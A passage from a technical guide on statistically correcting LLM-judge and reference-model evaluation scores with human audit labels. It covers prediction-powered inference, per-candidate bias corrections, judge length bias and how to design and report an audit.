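The actual reduction in human labels is usually well below the limit. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, scoring a candidate with 60% accuracy takes 2.7 times as many human labels without the judge as with it. For a candidate with 90% accuracy, the factor is 1.6. Dorner and colleagues calculated the highest possible factor on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, and it was often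 much lower. Using the probability that the judge gave to each answer, instead of a plain match or mismatch, raised the factor a little.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply to per-document Jaccard similarity or F1, which can take many values, but the 1/(1 − ρ²) formula still does. In the worked example, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from about 2.2 times as many human labels alone.

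### A separate correction for each candidate

Measuring the reference model's errors once and applying the same correction to every candidate doesn't work if the reference model's labels are biased towards some candidates, such as models closely related to it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 documents, a candidate with no connection to the reference model was 80% accurate but scored 72.7%, so its correction was +7.3 points. After training on the reference model's labels, the candidate was 82% accurate but scored 87%, so it needed a correction of −5 points. Adding the old correction to the new score would give 94.3%, and using the old sensitivity and specificity in the Rogan-Gladen formula would give 96.5%. Both are further from the true 82% than the uncorrected 87%.

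Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge model read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

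| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When both models share the same error rates, the corrected difference is the uncorrected difference divided by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J was 0.38 for Qwen, so the correction turned a wrong difference of −12.7 points into −33. J was 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Only prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead. The overstatement could be due to chance, because the experiment used a single random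 split of the questions.

Using the same judge error rates for both models was also misleading on maths questions, even though the judge did better there and its J didn't differ significantly between the models. The models' true accuracies were almost identical, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, but treating a small difference only as a reason for less concern.

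The correction can also be needed when the judge's scores agree closely with human ones. In a demonstration with constructed data, Arawjo compares two versions of a program that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The new version is truly better by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but its feedback is shorter, and the judge gives longer feedback higher scores. The new version is therefore 0.08 points behind by the judge's scores, even though their agreement with human scores is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the scores with human labels for just 15 items from each version gives the new version a lead of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

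### Limiting or modelling the judge's errors

Audit samples are often small, so estimates of a judge's error rates for each candidate can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* instead uses the audit sample to calculate a plausible range for each error rate. It then finds the combination of candidate accuracy and error rates within those ranges that best fits both the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

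The limits make the estimate steadier, but they can introduce a small bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the same as adding 10% more human labels. A version that grouped the items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

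The paper's theory also explains why borrowing error rates from another candidate is dangerous. If the borrowed rates are wrong by a fixed amount, the estimate has a bias that collecting more data won't remove. The estimate's lower variance can be worth that bias when there are few labels, but an unbiased method is better when there are many.

Another approach tries to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, by modelling it instead of using human labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that a judge's choices between pairs of answers don't contain enough information to do this. If detailed answers usually win, the judge may be biased towards detail, or the detailed answers may be better. Raising the assumed quality of every detailed answer and lowering the assumed bias by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged.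 In 48 sets of real verdicts, collecting up to 26 times as many comparisons added no information about which explanation was right.

Software that reports a "debiased" score from such data therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues built answers for which this was true, the correction helped five inexpensive judges find the best answers. The correction made the results worse on real summaries, where people preferred longer ones.

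One solution is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version, so that any preference between them must be bias. Another is to use a few trusted comparisons to decide whether to apply the correction. With at least 10 of these comparisons, no harmful correction passed the check in 6,000 trials, but helpful ones often failed it.

Scores against a reference model can't separate a candidate's accuracy from the reference model's errors without human labels or some other trusted source.

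### Comparing corrected scores

Although each candidate needs its own correction, in extraction they can all share the same human labels, including models released after the audit.

The evaluator should also compare candidates document by document. Suppose a second candidate scores 0.82 against the reference model on all 5,000 documents. On the 200 audited documents, it scores 0.81 against the reference model and 0.78 against the human labels. Its corrected score is 0.79, so it overtakes the first candidate, which fell from 0.85 to 0.77. But each corrected score has a margin of error of about 0.02, so their intervals overlap.

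Separate intervals don't account for both candidates' tendency to do badly on the same difficult documents. For a more precise comparison, the evaluator subtracts one candidate's score from the other's on every document and applies prediction-powered inference to the differences. If the differences measured against the reference model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the corrections to them have one of 0.12, the second candidate leads by 0.02 ± 0.017, which is just enough to conclude that it is better.

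### Designing the audit

The following design adapts Arawjo's steps for LLM judges to extraction.

1. **Finish the setup first.** The evaluator fixes the reference model's prompt, the matching rule and the measure before anyone looks at the audit labels. Any tuning has to use other documents. Even an informal change to the prompt after reading a few disagreements makes the reference model look more accurate on the audit sample than it is elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

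2. **Draw the documents at random.** They should come from the collection that the final score will describe, and the evaluator should choose whole documents. Picking the ones that are short, convenient or already labelled can bias the correction. If rare types of document matter, the evaluator can sample more of them, but has to calculate each type's correction separately and weight it by that type's share of the collection.

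3. **Label them blind.** Annotators extract the items from the source documents without seeing the output of the reference model or any candidate. If they start from a model's list, they may keep its errors, and the correction will miss them. At least two people should label some of the documents independently so that the evaluator can measure human agreement.

4. **Choose the sample size from the margin required.** A pilot of about 30 documents gives a rough standard deviation for the difference between the two scores. The number of documents needed is then about (1.96 × standard deviation / margin)². With a standard deviation of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 takes about 35 documents, 0.02 takes about 216, and 0.01 takes about 864. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison and gives no corrected statistics for fewer than 15.

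5. **Score every candidate twice on the audit sample.** One score is against the human labels and the other is against the reference model, with the same matching rule for both. The evaluator then calculates each candidate's correction, its interval and ρ. If ρ² is below 0.2, the human-only score is simpler and about as precise.

6. **Be suspicious of perfect agreement.** If the two scores are identical on all 30 audited documents, the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty from the audit. But 30 documents without a discrepancy are compatible with discrepancies in up to about 10% of the collection. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the audit sample, one that the judge wrongly accepts and one that it wrongly rejects, and disclosing this.

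A published result should include enough detail for readers to check the correction:

- the exact versions and prompts of the reference model and the candidates, and the matching rule
- how the evaluator chose the audited documents, how many there were, and any departure from random sampling
- who labelled the documents, how often they agreed, and how they settled disagreements
- each candidate's score against the reference model on all documents, and both of its scores on the audit sample
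- each candidate's corrected score, the method used and the 95% interval
- ρ and the effective sample size for each candidate, or sensitivity and specificity for a Rogan-Gladen correction
- for each comparison, the corrected difference between the candidates and its interval
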